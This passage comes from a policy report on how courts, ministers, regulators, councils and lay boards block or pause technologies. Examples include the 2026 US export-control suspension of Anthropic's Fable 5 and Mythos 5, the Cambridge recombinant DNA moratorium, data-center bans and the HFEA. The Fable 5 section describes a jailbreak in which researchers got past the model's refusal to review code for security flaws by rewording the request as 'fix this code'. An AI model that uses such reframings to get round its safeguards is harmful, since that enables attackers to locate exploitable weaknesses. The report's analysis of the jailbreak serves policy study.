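Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. News outlets had reported no decision by early December. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, although Anthropic has defeated the wider restrictions in California. The two statutes worked like separate vetoes, so Anthropic had to defeat both designations.

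A federal appeals court suspended the Minnesota legislature's ban on "nudification" tools, which use AI to turn a photograph of a real person into a sexual image. The bill passed the state Senate unanimously and drew only one opposing vote in the House, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*, and companies that broke the law faced penalties of up to $500,000. Elon Musk's company xAI sued three days before the law took effect on 1 August, claiming that it violated the right to free speech.

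In September Judge Donovan Frank refused a preliminary injunction. The Straits Times' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in xAI lawsuit* reports that he found the company had not shown irreparable harm and thought it had waited too long to seek emergency relief. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, granted an injunction for the duration of the appeal. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons.

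Under the order, Minnesota cannot enforce a ban that almost all of its legislators supported until the appeal ends, but the order did not decide that the law is unconstitutional. The judges gave no reasons. They may have thought xAI would probably win on free speech, or they may have disagreed with Frank about irreparable harm or delay. Legislators who want to protect people from these tools in the meantime therefore cannot tell whether a narrower law would survive.

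## Ministers and security officials

A minister can act within hours, without waiting for a lawsuit, and judges tend to defer to her when she cites national security. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary used this kind of power to cut off all users' access to two frontier models. The public record of the episode is long, but much of it consists of conflicting accounts from unnamed officials and company sources.

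### From release to recall

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards, including *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block those that might help a hacker. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that officials had not objected. A source in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) said that officials had approved it. The United States had no licensing law, which would have made clear which of these had happened.

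Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, found a *jailbreak*, a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that the model refused when the researchers gave it software with known flaws and asked it to review the code for security issues. When they asked it to "fix this code", it wrote repairs, which they turned by hand into scripts that tested the repairs. A model has to find a flaw before fixing it, so an attacker could use the same request to locate weaknesses.

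On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this on a call with White House officials about another matter. Fortune (2026) reported that they told him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that he did so the same day. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

Officials then spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, one of them said. An Anthropic source said a 1 p.m. call gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified national security threat. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

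### Why a rule about foreigners affected everyone

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation about goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

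The letter required a licence before Anthropic could transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times (2026). US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the rule applied to a German engineer in Seattle and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time and faced criminal penalties for mistakes, so it disabled both models for everybody. Checking people at login would not have been enough because, as Greenberg Traurig points out, businesses build models into internal tools and automated agents, through which a foreign employee might use Fable 5 without knowing it.

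Lutnick seems to have wanted the models taken offline. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called him that night after realising this would have to happen, and Lutnick replied that it was the goal. If that account is right, the government wanted to stop a product and used a rule about foreigners because export law was the power it had.

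It is doubtful that export law gave Lutnick that power. Mayer Brown notes that the department concluded in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and that a bill then before Congress would have granted the authority the letter relied on. The regulation on military intelligence also applies to particular countries, while the letter covered the whole world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Lutnick had exceeded his authority. He withdrew the controls 18 days after imposing them, much sooner than courts usually settle such questions.

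### The return of the models

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to argue that it had already dealt with the problem. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, and the National Security Agency (NSA) disagreed, according to a US official quoted by Axios, and Anthropic made further changes.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5, which had more safeguards, stayed offline. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense only if officials trusted a short list of known users more than any safeguard.

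On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him citing his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented". Fable 5 became available again the next day, after an absence of about 19 days. Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the technique described in Amazon's report. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing.

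### Who knew what on 12 June

Amazon provided the first measurement, and Lutnick made the decision at President Trump's direction. Lutnick had spent his career running a financial firm, and Bessent, who raised the alarm, had managed a hedge fund. They had access to excellent technical advice, but it is unclear how much they had received before the letter went out.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When members pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said this work belonged to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). The US official who spoke to Axios said the government ran its own tests once it was clear the issue needed attention, which leaves it unclear whether the tests came before or after the letter.

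CAISI's part in the second half of June is clearer. With the NSA, it rejected Anthropic's first fixes. It also tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". Both findings can be true, since a safeguard may stop nearly every attack and still fail against one, but the second comes from the company that CAISI was testing. If CAISI ran its main tests only after the letter, the minister decided before those results were available. That is defensible in an emergency if the results can change the decision, as they apparently did here.

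### How dangerous was the bypass?

Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed nothing special, because in its own tests less capable models, including its older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had a strong financial interest in reaching this conclusion, since it was losing customers every day the order lasted and had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public.

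Some outsiders reached the same conclusion. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security and has held two government advisory roles on cybersecurity, read the Amazon report and thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it. She told the Washington Examiner that the researchers had used only flaws that were already public or that they had planted themselves (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*). About 100 security professionals signed an open letter arguing that Mythos-class models are very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good" at it. Neither Moussouris nor many of the signatories are fully independent. Anthropic chose Moussouris and gave her the report, although she says the company is not paying her, according to an Atlantic article that Willison (2026) quotes. Many of the signatories use such models in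 their work and wanted them back.

Their argument is strong but limited. Amazon's result is evidence of a serious breach only if a serious breach was more likely to produce it than a trivial one. If a small, cheap model can produce the same output, the researchers would have got it in either case.

The government's concern was slightly different and depended on how capable the model was. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not reach the level of Mythos. Kahn reports that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks that Britain's AI Security Institute uses to test hacking ability. If a three-word request could get past the classifiers guarding such a model, officials could reasonably wonder what a more determined attacker would obtain. An attacker would keep whatever the model had already written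 even if Anthropic withdrew the model from its servers.

Anthropic compared what the bypass had produced with what other models could produce, while the government compared the abilities restricted by Mythos's safeguards with those restricted by other models' safeguards. A fairly small chance that the bypass extended to Mythos's full abilities could justify a short halt. The government has not published an estimate of that chance, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was high enough to justify blocking the model.

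### How the order was made

The order did badly on most of the seven conditions for a reliable lay veto. Its legal trigger was an "unacceptable risk" that the models would reach foreign military intelligence, and two officials reading the same file could easily disagree about whether a risk is unacceptable.

The reasons were also unclear. Lutnick's letter concerned foreign spies, while the conversations with Anthropic concerned the jailbreak. The company had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). An earlier quarrel may explain the difference. The White House says it had threatened export controls a couple of weeks before, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close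 to Anthropic says the company ended that access without any threat. Suspicion about who was using Mythos fits the letter better than a jailbreak of Fable does, but the government has not explained how much each contributed.

The government did not clearly treat similar cases alike, since no other developer received such a letter, even though other developers' models could reportedly produce the same output. Officials and people familiar with their thinking also talked a great deal about Anthropic's attitude. One such person complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness", and Axios also reported a suggestion that a change of attitude might be enough to settle the dispute. A developer that dismisses a reported flaw may well handle the next one badly, so its attitude is some evidence of risk. But a veto that depends on how well a company gets on with the White House will be based partly on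 something other than danger. The Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic over its supply chain designation, and although a White House official called the two disputes unrelated, the history makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether Anthropic's relations with the government affected the decision.

The controls applied "until further notice". Lutnick published no test for ending them, so the company had to find out in meetings what would satisfy him. Kessler confirmed that no interagency review took place and said that none was required, although the State, Defense and Energy departments do review applications for export licences. Imposing the licence requirement was therefore easier than granting a licence under it would have been, which makes false blocks more likely.

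The order did better on independent measurement. CAISI and the NSA had their own specialists and could reject Anthropic's fixes, and the controls ended after they and other agencies were satisfied. The order was also fast and easily reversed. A government that really had found a dangerous flaw in a model's safeguards would need to act about as quickly, and few critics deny this. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a statutory process based on technical facts.

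### What the suspension cost

The order deprived defenders of their best tool, at least temporarily. Moussouris argues that defenders need a model to fix flaws, explain the fixes and write tests to confirm that they work, which is almost exactly what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do. The organisations using Mythos 5 to search their own systems lost access to it for two weeks or more. They could still use Opus 4.8 and rival models, so what they lost was the best model's advantage over those. Attackers who had been using Fable 5 lost the same advantage. There is no public estimate of how many flaws went unrepaired or how many attacks the order prevented.

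Some of the order's drawbacks persisted after it ended. The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, according to Anthropic, but it also stops more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging and passes them to Opus 4.8. Moussouris had warned that any fix would weaken the model for defence. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from a newsletter whose publisher, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board, reports that users also complained that Fable 5 now refused basic biology questions. The fix Anthropic described was for cybersecurity, so the order may not have caused those refusals.

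Businesses learned that they could lose a supplier on a Friday night. De Mooy (2026) observes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that universities, banks and health systems now depend on models that officials can switch off without published criteria or a defined route to reinstatement. Foreign customers have more reason to worry because the order was formally about them, and some governments may respond by funding their own models.

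### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order that was supposed to make such actions more orderly. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2026) gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models score highly enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get it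 early.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may come well before a public release. The order does not specify what happens after the 30 days, or how quickly officials must decide whether a model is covered. It also deals only with cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen might never be covered.

Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order therefore gives nobody a formal veto. An administration official nevertheless accused Anthropic of failing to "honor" the order by releasing Fable 5, when the agencies had not yet designed the framework.

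They reportedly finished it in early August, and the White House decided to keep it secret. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed basic points that remained unknown, including which models it covers and whether developers may share those models with foreign governments.

Some secrecy is reasonable. A developer that knew the questions in a hacking test could train its model to fail them, and an adversary could learn what American spies fear most. There is less reason to hide the threshold that determines which models are covered. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know in advance whether their models are covered. De Mooy points out that export rules for encryption have long used public measures, such as key length, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. Officials could do the same for AI by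 publishing a rough screen and keeping the detailed tests secret.

### A licence in all but name?

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that this amounts to licensing. The centre is a progressive think tank critical of the administration, but the argument rests mostly on what companies did. On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released its model GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. OpenAI acted as if it needed a licence when it postponed the broad launch until officials approved.

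The administration replies that the framework is voluntary and that the order expressly rules out licensing. David Sacks, Trump's first AI czar, told journalists that the order was meant for large jumps in hacking ability, not for every new version of a model. He also said that 30 days, reduced from the 90 allowed in an earlier draft, was short enough for companies to take part without delaying releases.

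The review is voluntary, and a developer that skipped it would break no rule in the order. However, S&P Global reports that Kessler told the House committee that companies now know about the "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model whose developer ignores the order's pathway. An official had already told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. Because the threat of a stop order is credible, a prudent developer will wait for permission even though no statute requires it.

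The system may therefore be worse for developers than a licence. A licensing statute normally gives applicants published criteria, a written decision and a way to appeal, whereas a developer that volunteers for a review has nothing to appeal against. De Mooy would fix this by letting the release go ahead when the review period expires, unless officials invoke a specific legal power and give written reasons. She would also require criteria for choosing the roughly 100 organisations that get early access, since a place on that list is commercially valuable. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that presidents may need a temporary power of this kind, but he objects to one person holding it in secret.

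In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of another new body, the Super Intelligence Force, which will also consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton is a corporate lawyer and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that he is not an AI researcher. The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should do. If that period began with the announcement, the report is due around the start of February 2027.

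The Super Intelligence Force will review how companies report hacks and other incidents, and suggest how to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Its reported tasks do not include blocking models. If Clayton keeps to the charter's wording, he will probably recommend better use of powers like Lutnick's and leave new ones to Congress.

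### Regulators with a mandate

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has also made a popular chatbot unavailable throughout the country, but it acted under a law written to allow such interventions. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets data protection authorities restrict or ban the processing of personal data, and companies can challenge their decisions in court. Italy's parliament elects the Garante's four members. In 2023 they were two law professors, a lawyer and a former member of parliament, so they were a lay body on language models, though not on data protection.

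On 30 March 2023 the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there in response. The authority's published grounds were that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, appeared to have no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, produced inaccurate statements about people, and did not check whether users were over 13, the minimum age in its own terms.

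Twelve days later the Garante set out what OpenAI had to do by 30 April. The company had to publish a notice about its use of data, rely on consent or legitimate interest as the legal basis for training, and ask users to confirm their age. It also had to let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, object to the use of their data and have false statements about them corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. The Garante allowed more time for a proper age verification system. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April.

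Anyone could read those conditions and check whether OpenAI had met them, which nobody could do for Fable 5. But the comparison is somewhat too favorable to Italy. A privacy notice is much easier to specify than a safe level of hacking ability, and the Garante could see that the notice was missing without testing the model. Its first order was also an emergency measure, issued before the detailed conditions. ChatGPT was unavailable for about four weeks, longer than Fable 5, so a clear legal mandate did not make the block shorter.

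The Garante also acted against the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. It asked the companies behind the chatbot what data they collected, for what purpose and on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. They answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January, two days after announcing its questions, the Garante called the reply completely insufficient, ordered them to stop processing Italians' data and opened an investigation. It did not publish a list of steps like the one it had given OpenAI, and such conditions are difficult to agree with a company that denies operating in the country. DeepSeek had published the weights of its main models, so the order could reach the company's own service but not copies running elsewhere.

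Malaysia blocked xAI's chatbot Grok on 11 January 2026, after people had used it to make sexual images of real women and children. The country's communications regulator had sent two notices that month and complained that the replies it received relied mainly on users to report abuse. It promised to restore access once effective safeguards were in place, and did so on 23 January. That condition was vaguer than any on Italy's list. But officials could try the prompts themselves and look at the results, so they depended much less on experts than Lutnick did when he had to decide what a software patch revealed about Mythos.

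## Local councils and licensing boards

Councils and licensing boards mostly decide before a project can go ahead, one building, clinic or fleet of cars at a time, whereas ministers usually act against products already in use. Councils and boards were also ruling on new technologies long before AI, so some of their decisions are old enough to judge by the results.

### Cambridge and recombinant DNA

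The best-documented lay veto over a new technology comes from Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard University and MIT. *Recombinant DNA* research, in which scientists place DNA from one organism in another, was new in the 1970s, and some biologists feared that an altered bacterium might escape a laboratory and spread disease. Scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to agree on precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, then wrote guidelines that sorted experiments by the physical containment they needed, from P1 for the safest to P4 for the most dangerous. *The Insights of Radical Science in the CRISPR Gene-Editing Era* (Botelho, 2019) notes that scholars of science have long criticised Asilomar as insular.

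Harvard planned to build a special containment laboratory for this research. On 23 June 1976, the day the NIH released its guidelines, Mayor Alfred Vellucci held a public hearing to question Harvard's scientists. After a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. Less dangerous work could continue. The council later extended the moratorium by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*.

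The council also set up a citizen panel, the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, and the city manager chose its members. The panel had seven residents according to Cambridge Day, or eight according to Dalton in *DNA, Eventually*. They included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company, a scholar of urban development and a physician. None had done biological research, although the physician specialised in infectious diseases. The city asked them only whether P3 experiments might harm public health in Cambridge, not whether people should alter living things at all.

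The board met twice a week for four months, or about 35 times on one question, and heard arguments from both sides, as a jury would. A judge has far less time before ruling on a preliminary injunction. Cambridge Day reports that the scientists who favoured the research argued their case in a more polished way and that the existing data supported them. Goldman's warning about smooth witnesses applies to the polish, but the members had months to judge the substance of the arguments.

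The board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead with extra safeguards. In January 1977 Vellucci tried to extend the moratorium by another 90 days, but the council agreed to only 30. In February, after a seven-month moratorium, the council wrote the board's recommendations into law (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*).

The NIH already required universities to have biohazard committees. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant Molecule Technology* required safety training and added representatives of the laboratory technicians, who would have been the first to fall ill if something escaped. The board behind these additions, a panel of non-scientists, also wanted P3 experiments to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory, and wanted universities to monitor whether the organisms survived in the people who worked with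 them. A permanent Cambridge Biohazards Committee took over the monitoring. By December 1977, three members of the original board were advising the committee on how to do it, according to Dahl (1977), in *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals*.

No epidemic followed, and the NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978. The moratorium did disrupt some research. Tom Maniatis, a young Harvard biologist who went on to develop important techniques for isolating genes, moved his laboratory to Cold Spring Harbor because of the controversy, according to Gizmodo. A retrospective by GBH (2026), Boston's public broadcaster, credits the hearings with helping Cambridge become the world centre of biotechnology. Clear local rules may well have reassured companies that were deciding where to build. But Cambridge also had Harvard, MIT and several large hospitals in or near it, and the biotechnology industry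 around San Francisco grew just as impressively without a citizen board.

The Cambridge case is good evidence that people with no scientific training can follow a technical dispute if they have enough time, and that they may notice risks to people whom the experts overlooked. It is weak evidence that they decide accurately, because the research turned out to be much safer than its critics feared, and a board that approved everything would also have been right. If a competent board approves 90 percent of safe projects and a board that tosses a coin approves half, one correct approval less than doubles the odds that a board is competent rather than guessing. Nobody knows what the Cambridge board would have done with a dangerous technology.

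The board also had advantages that few lay bodies will have with AI. The NIH guidelines gave it a technical standard to start from. Critics of the research included the Harvard biologists George Wald and Ruth Hubbard, who could dispute the evidence as equals. The two universities also had less to lose from a seven-month delay than a company racing its competitors would. The case is famous partly because it went well, so it would be a mistake to treat it as typical.

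### Three ways to stop a data center

Cambridge's council ruled on experiments that its citizens feared. The councils that now stop data centers are ruling mostly on buildings.

Refusing zoning approval is the oldest way for a council to block a project. Zoning law divides a town into districts and lists what owners may build in each. If a site's district does not allow a data center, the developer must ask the council to rezone the land or grant a special permit. Residents speak at a hearing, a planning board usually gives advice, and the council votes. Developers often withdraw when they expect to lose. Smartland Energy withdrew its $900 million proposal in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, after residents filled public meetings about it, according to Common Dreams' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*. A refusal does not always stop a project. Fortune (2026) reports that construction of a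 $16 billion data center in Saline, Michigan, began weeks after the town voted against it. The developer had sued, and the township settled.

Officials usually order a moratorium, or pause, so that they can write new rules. Some local moratoriums last 180 days. On 14 July 2026 New York became the first state to halt construction of large data centers, for up to a year. By then, according to S&P Global, legislators in 14 other states had considered bills to ban or delay large data centers, but six of those bills had failed and a governor had vetoed another. Moratoriums can also be challenged in court, and Hill County, Texas, rescinded one after a developer sued, according to TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* (2026).

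Residents can bypass the council with a ballot measure. In Upper Sandusky, after Smartland withdrew, residents worked with lawyers on a charter amendment to ban data centers drawing more than 25 megawatts. They needed 212 valid signatures to put it on the November ballot. Officials accepted only 192 of the 301 they first submitted, so they collected more hours before the deadline and finished with 229. More than 76 percent of voters then backed the measure. Sunbury, another Ohio town, passed a similar cap, which blocked a planned $2 billion Amazon data center.

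Trackers count the November measures differently, depending on what they include. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) has the most complete tally, listing 41 measures in 10 states. Voters favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of the 41 votes. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters declined to require public hearings before the city approved large industrial projects (Engadget, *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*). Some communities chose to be consulted instead of imposing a ban. In April, 66 percent of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted to require the city to get voter approval for special tax districts costing more than $10 million, a common way to subsidise large developments (Ballotpedia, *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, 2026).

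Ballot measures are harder to reverse than council votes. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) reports that one Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and that only another public vote can lift it. A council that wrongly blocks a data center can reconsider when a better proposal arrives, but a town bound by such a measure has to organise another election first, even if cooling technology improves in the second year.

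State law often protects projects that already have approvals, so these votes to restrain the industry mainly affect later applicants. The National Law Review points out that existing data centers then face less competition and may be able to charge higher rents.

### How many projects have councils stopped?

Several firms count the data centers that local opposition has stopped. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) covers the first quarter, and Uko (2026), in *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*, reports the same firm's second-quarter figures. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, gives Relae's third-quarter count. Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives totals from Heatmap Pro, the data service of a climate news site.

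| Compiler | Period in 2026 | Outcome counted | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January–March | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch, via Uko | April–June | Blocked | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae, via McLaren | July–September | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |
| Heatmap Pro, via Random Lengths News | July–September | Cancelled | — | About $130 billion |
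| Heatmap Pro, via Random Lengths News | January–September | Cancelled | — | At least $260 billion |

The two estimates for the third quarter differ by a factor of two, and the rows can't be added together. All the compilers agree that refusals have become much more common. Relae counted 16 cancellations, up from seven in the same quarter of 2025, and Heatmap counted two in all of 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026). Relae's breakdown is the most useful for studying vetoes. Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 projects and ended four more through zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five.

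Heatmap thinks its dollar figures are too low, because developers disclose the planned investment for only about 60 percent of projects. Such figures may also exaggerate what the industry lost, because developers announce many projects that they would never have built, and a developer refused in one town can apply in another. The industry is still growing quickly. In the main North American markets, the capacity under construction in the first half of 2026 reached a record 7,481 megawatts, almost 25 percent more than a year earlier, according to Data Center Frontier's *CBRE* (2026). Developers must have obtained permits for much of that construction before the recent wave of refusals, so a slowdown could still come.

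### The Texas pause

Texas paused approvals for large data centers to connect to the electricity grid. In a letter on 3 August 2026, Governor Abbott told the Public Utility Commission and ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, to audit every data center seeking a connection before approving any more (Abbott, 2026). ERCOT responded the same day by pausing both its first group study of large power users and approvals to switch on data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more. In September Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centers.

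The pause had a sensible technical basis. Developers had asked ERCOT for about 474 gigawatts, more than five times the highest demand the grid has ever met, and about 90 percent of the new requests were for data centers. In September, ERCOT provisionally put 204 projects (66.4 gigawatts) in its top tier and excluded 373 projects (302.2 gigawatts) from the study, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. A regulator cannot plan a grid without knowing which of these projects are real, and an audit can find that out. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that 93 percent of 465 projects had answered ERCOT's questions by November. The pause therefore met the main condition for a worthwhile delay, because it produced information that could change the decisions.

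The environmental regulator had resumed issuing permits by 16 November, after Abbott's office told it that ERCOT had finished gathering information about effects on communities. ERCOT had not yet published its findings, and the campaign group Public Citizen complained that the regulator had neither shared them with communities nor explained how it would use them in its permit decisions. The grid pause still appeared to be in force on 28 November. ERCOT's reports are due on 10 December, and the utility commission plans to discuss them a week later. Abbott lost re-election in November to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passes new laws, so a pause first tied to a fixed task could continue until legislators act.

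The order may not apply in about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, or to data centers that generate all their own power, according to the National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). A developer that wants to build quickly therefore has a reason to install its own gas turbines, which would ease strain on the grid but increase air pollution.

### Power and water, not dangerous AI

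Abbott's letter lists electricity supply, water use, public subsidies, noise, traffic and project ownership as subjects for the audit. It does not mention any danger from AI systems themselves. Local opponents raise much the same concerns. An early summary by Data Center Watch, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, lists higher utility bills, water consumption, noise, property values and the loss of green space as common themes.

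Councils' stated grounds may conceal other motives. Courts expect zoning decisions to rest on the use of land, so a councillor worried about superintelligence would still have to cite grounds such as noise. In an NBC exit poll that Engadget cites, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but the question combined the two, so the poll doesn't show how many people opposed data centers because they disliked AI.

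Councils are better placed than most lay bodies to judge the grounds they cite, because residents can hear a cooling fan and read an electricity bill. Councils still need engineers to forecast grid load or aquifer levels, and some popular limits look arbitrary. Critics quoted by the National Law Review question whether the 25-megawatt cap has a clear technical basis, although it roughly separates ordinary data centers from the vast campuses that worry people most.

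Local refusals barely distinguish dangerous AI projects from harmless ones. A council that objects to noise will block a data center for medical imaging as readily as one for training a frontier model. The size caps distinguish slightly better, though unintentionally, because frontier training uses far more power than ordinary web hosting. But the largest sites also run models for everyday users. A developer turned away from Ohio can also train the same model in another state.

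### A regulator with a lay majority

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) is a permanent and far more powerful version of the Cambridge board. It has licensed fertility clinics and research on human embryos since 1991. A government committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed such a body in 1984 and argued that doctors and scientists should not control it.

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 requires a lay majority on the authority it established. Ministers appoint all the members. Neither the chair nor the deputy chair may ever have been a doctor, worked with embryos, sperm or eggs outside the body, or helped to decide on funding for such research. At least a third but fewer than half of the other members must come from those groups. An authority of 14 members, for example, would have four or five specialists among its 12 ordinary members.

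Parliament settled some of the hardest questions itself. The law forbids anyone to keep a human embryo in a laboratory beyond 14 days, and the HFEA cannot license an exception. Within such limits, the HFEA decides case by case. Outside scientists review applications for research licences, an advisory committee follows new developments, and a separate committee decides which inherited diseases clinics may test embryos for. Experts advise the authority and cast some of its votes, but they cannot form a majority of its members.

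Mitochondrial donation is the best example of how this works. Some women carry faults in their mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, and can pass a fatal disease to their children. Doctors can avoid this by using healthy mitochondria from another woman's egg, so the child inherits a little DNA from a third person. Expert panels convened by the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) reviewed the technique four times between 2011 and 2016. Parliament legalised it in 2015, the HFEA agreed in December 2016 to allow it case by case, and a clinic in Newcastle got the first licence in 2017. In July 2025 the clinic's doctors reported that eight babies had been born, all healthy.

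Those results are encouraging, but eight children are too few to establish how safe the technique is, and some women will have grown too old to use it while the panels deliberated. In the United States, Congress has prevented the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to try it since 2015. Congress imposed this block without reviewing the evidence, so the HFEA's six years look slow compared with an ideal regulator, but not compared with the American approach.

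The authority has made mistakes too. In the 1990s it refused to let Diane Blood use sperm that doctors had taken from her dying husband, because he had not consented in writing. The Court of Appeal told it to reconsider because it had not properly considered her right under European law to seek treatment abroad. She had two sons after treatment in Belgium. The HFEA also has no power to stop clinics from selling unproven extra treatments, so it publishes ratings of the evidence and relies on patients to read them.

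The HFEA's false blocks are as hard to count as any other body's, but its record shows that a lay majority need not be hostile to new science. In 2016 it approved a British team's plan to edit genes in human embryos for research, the first time a national regulator had done so. Because it is a single authority, it also avoids the variation in decisions that Green and colleagues found when they sent one study to dozens of research ethics committees. People who propose licences for frontier models could easily copy its rule on membership, but they would find it much harder to identify a limit as clear as the 14-day limit on embryo research.

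### Two permits for a driverless car

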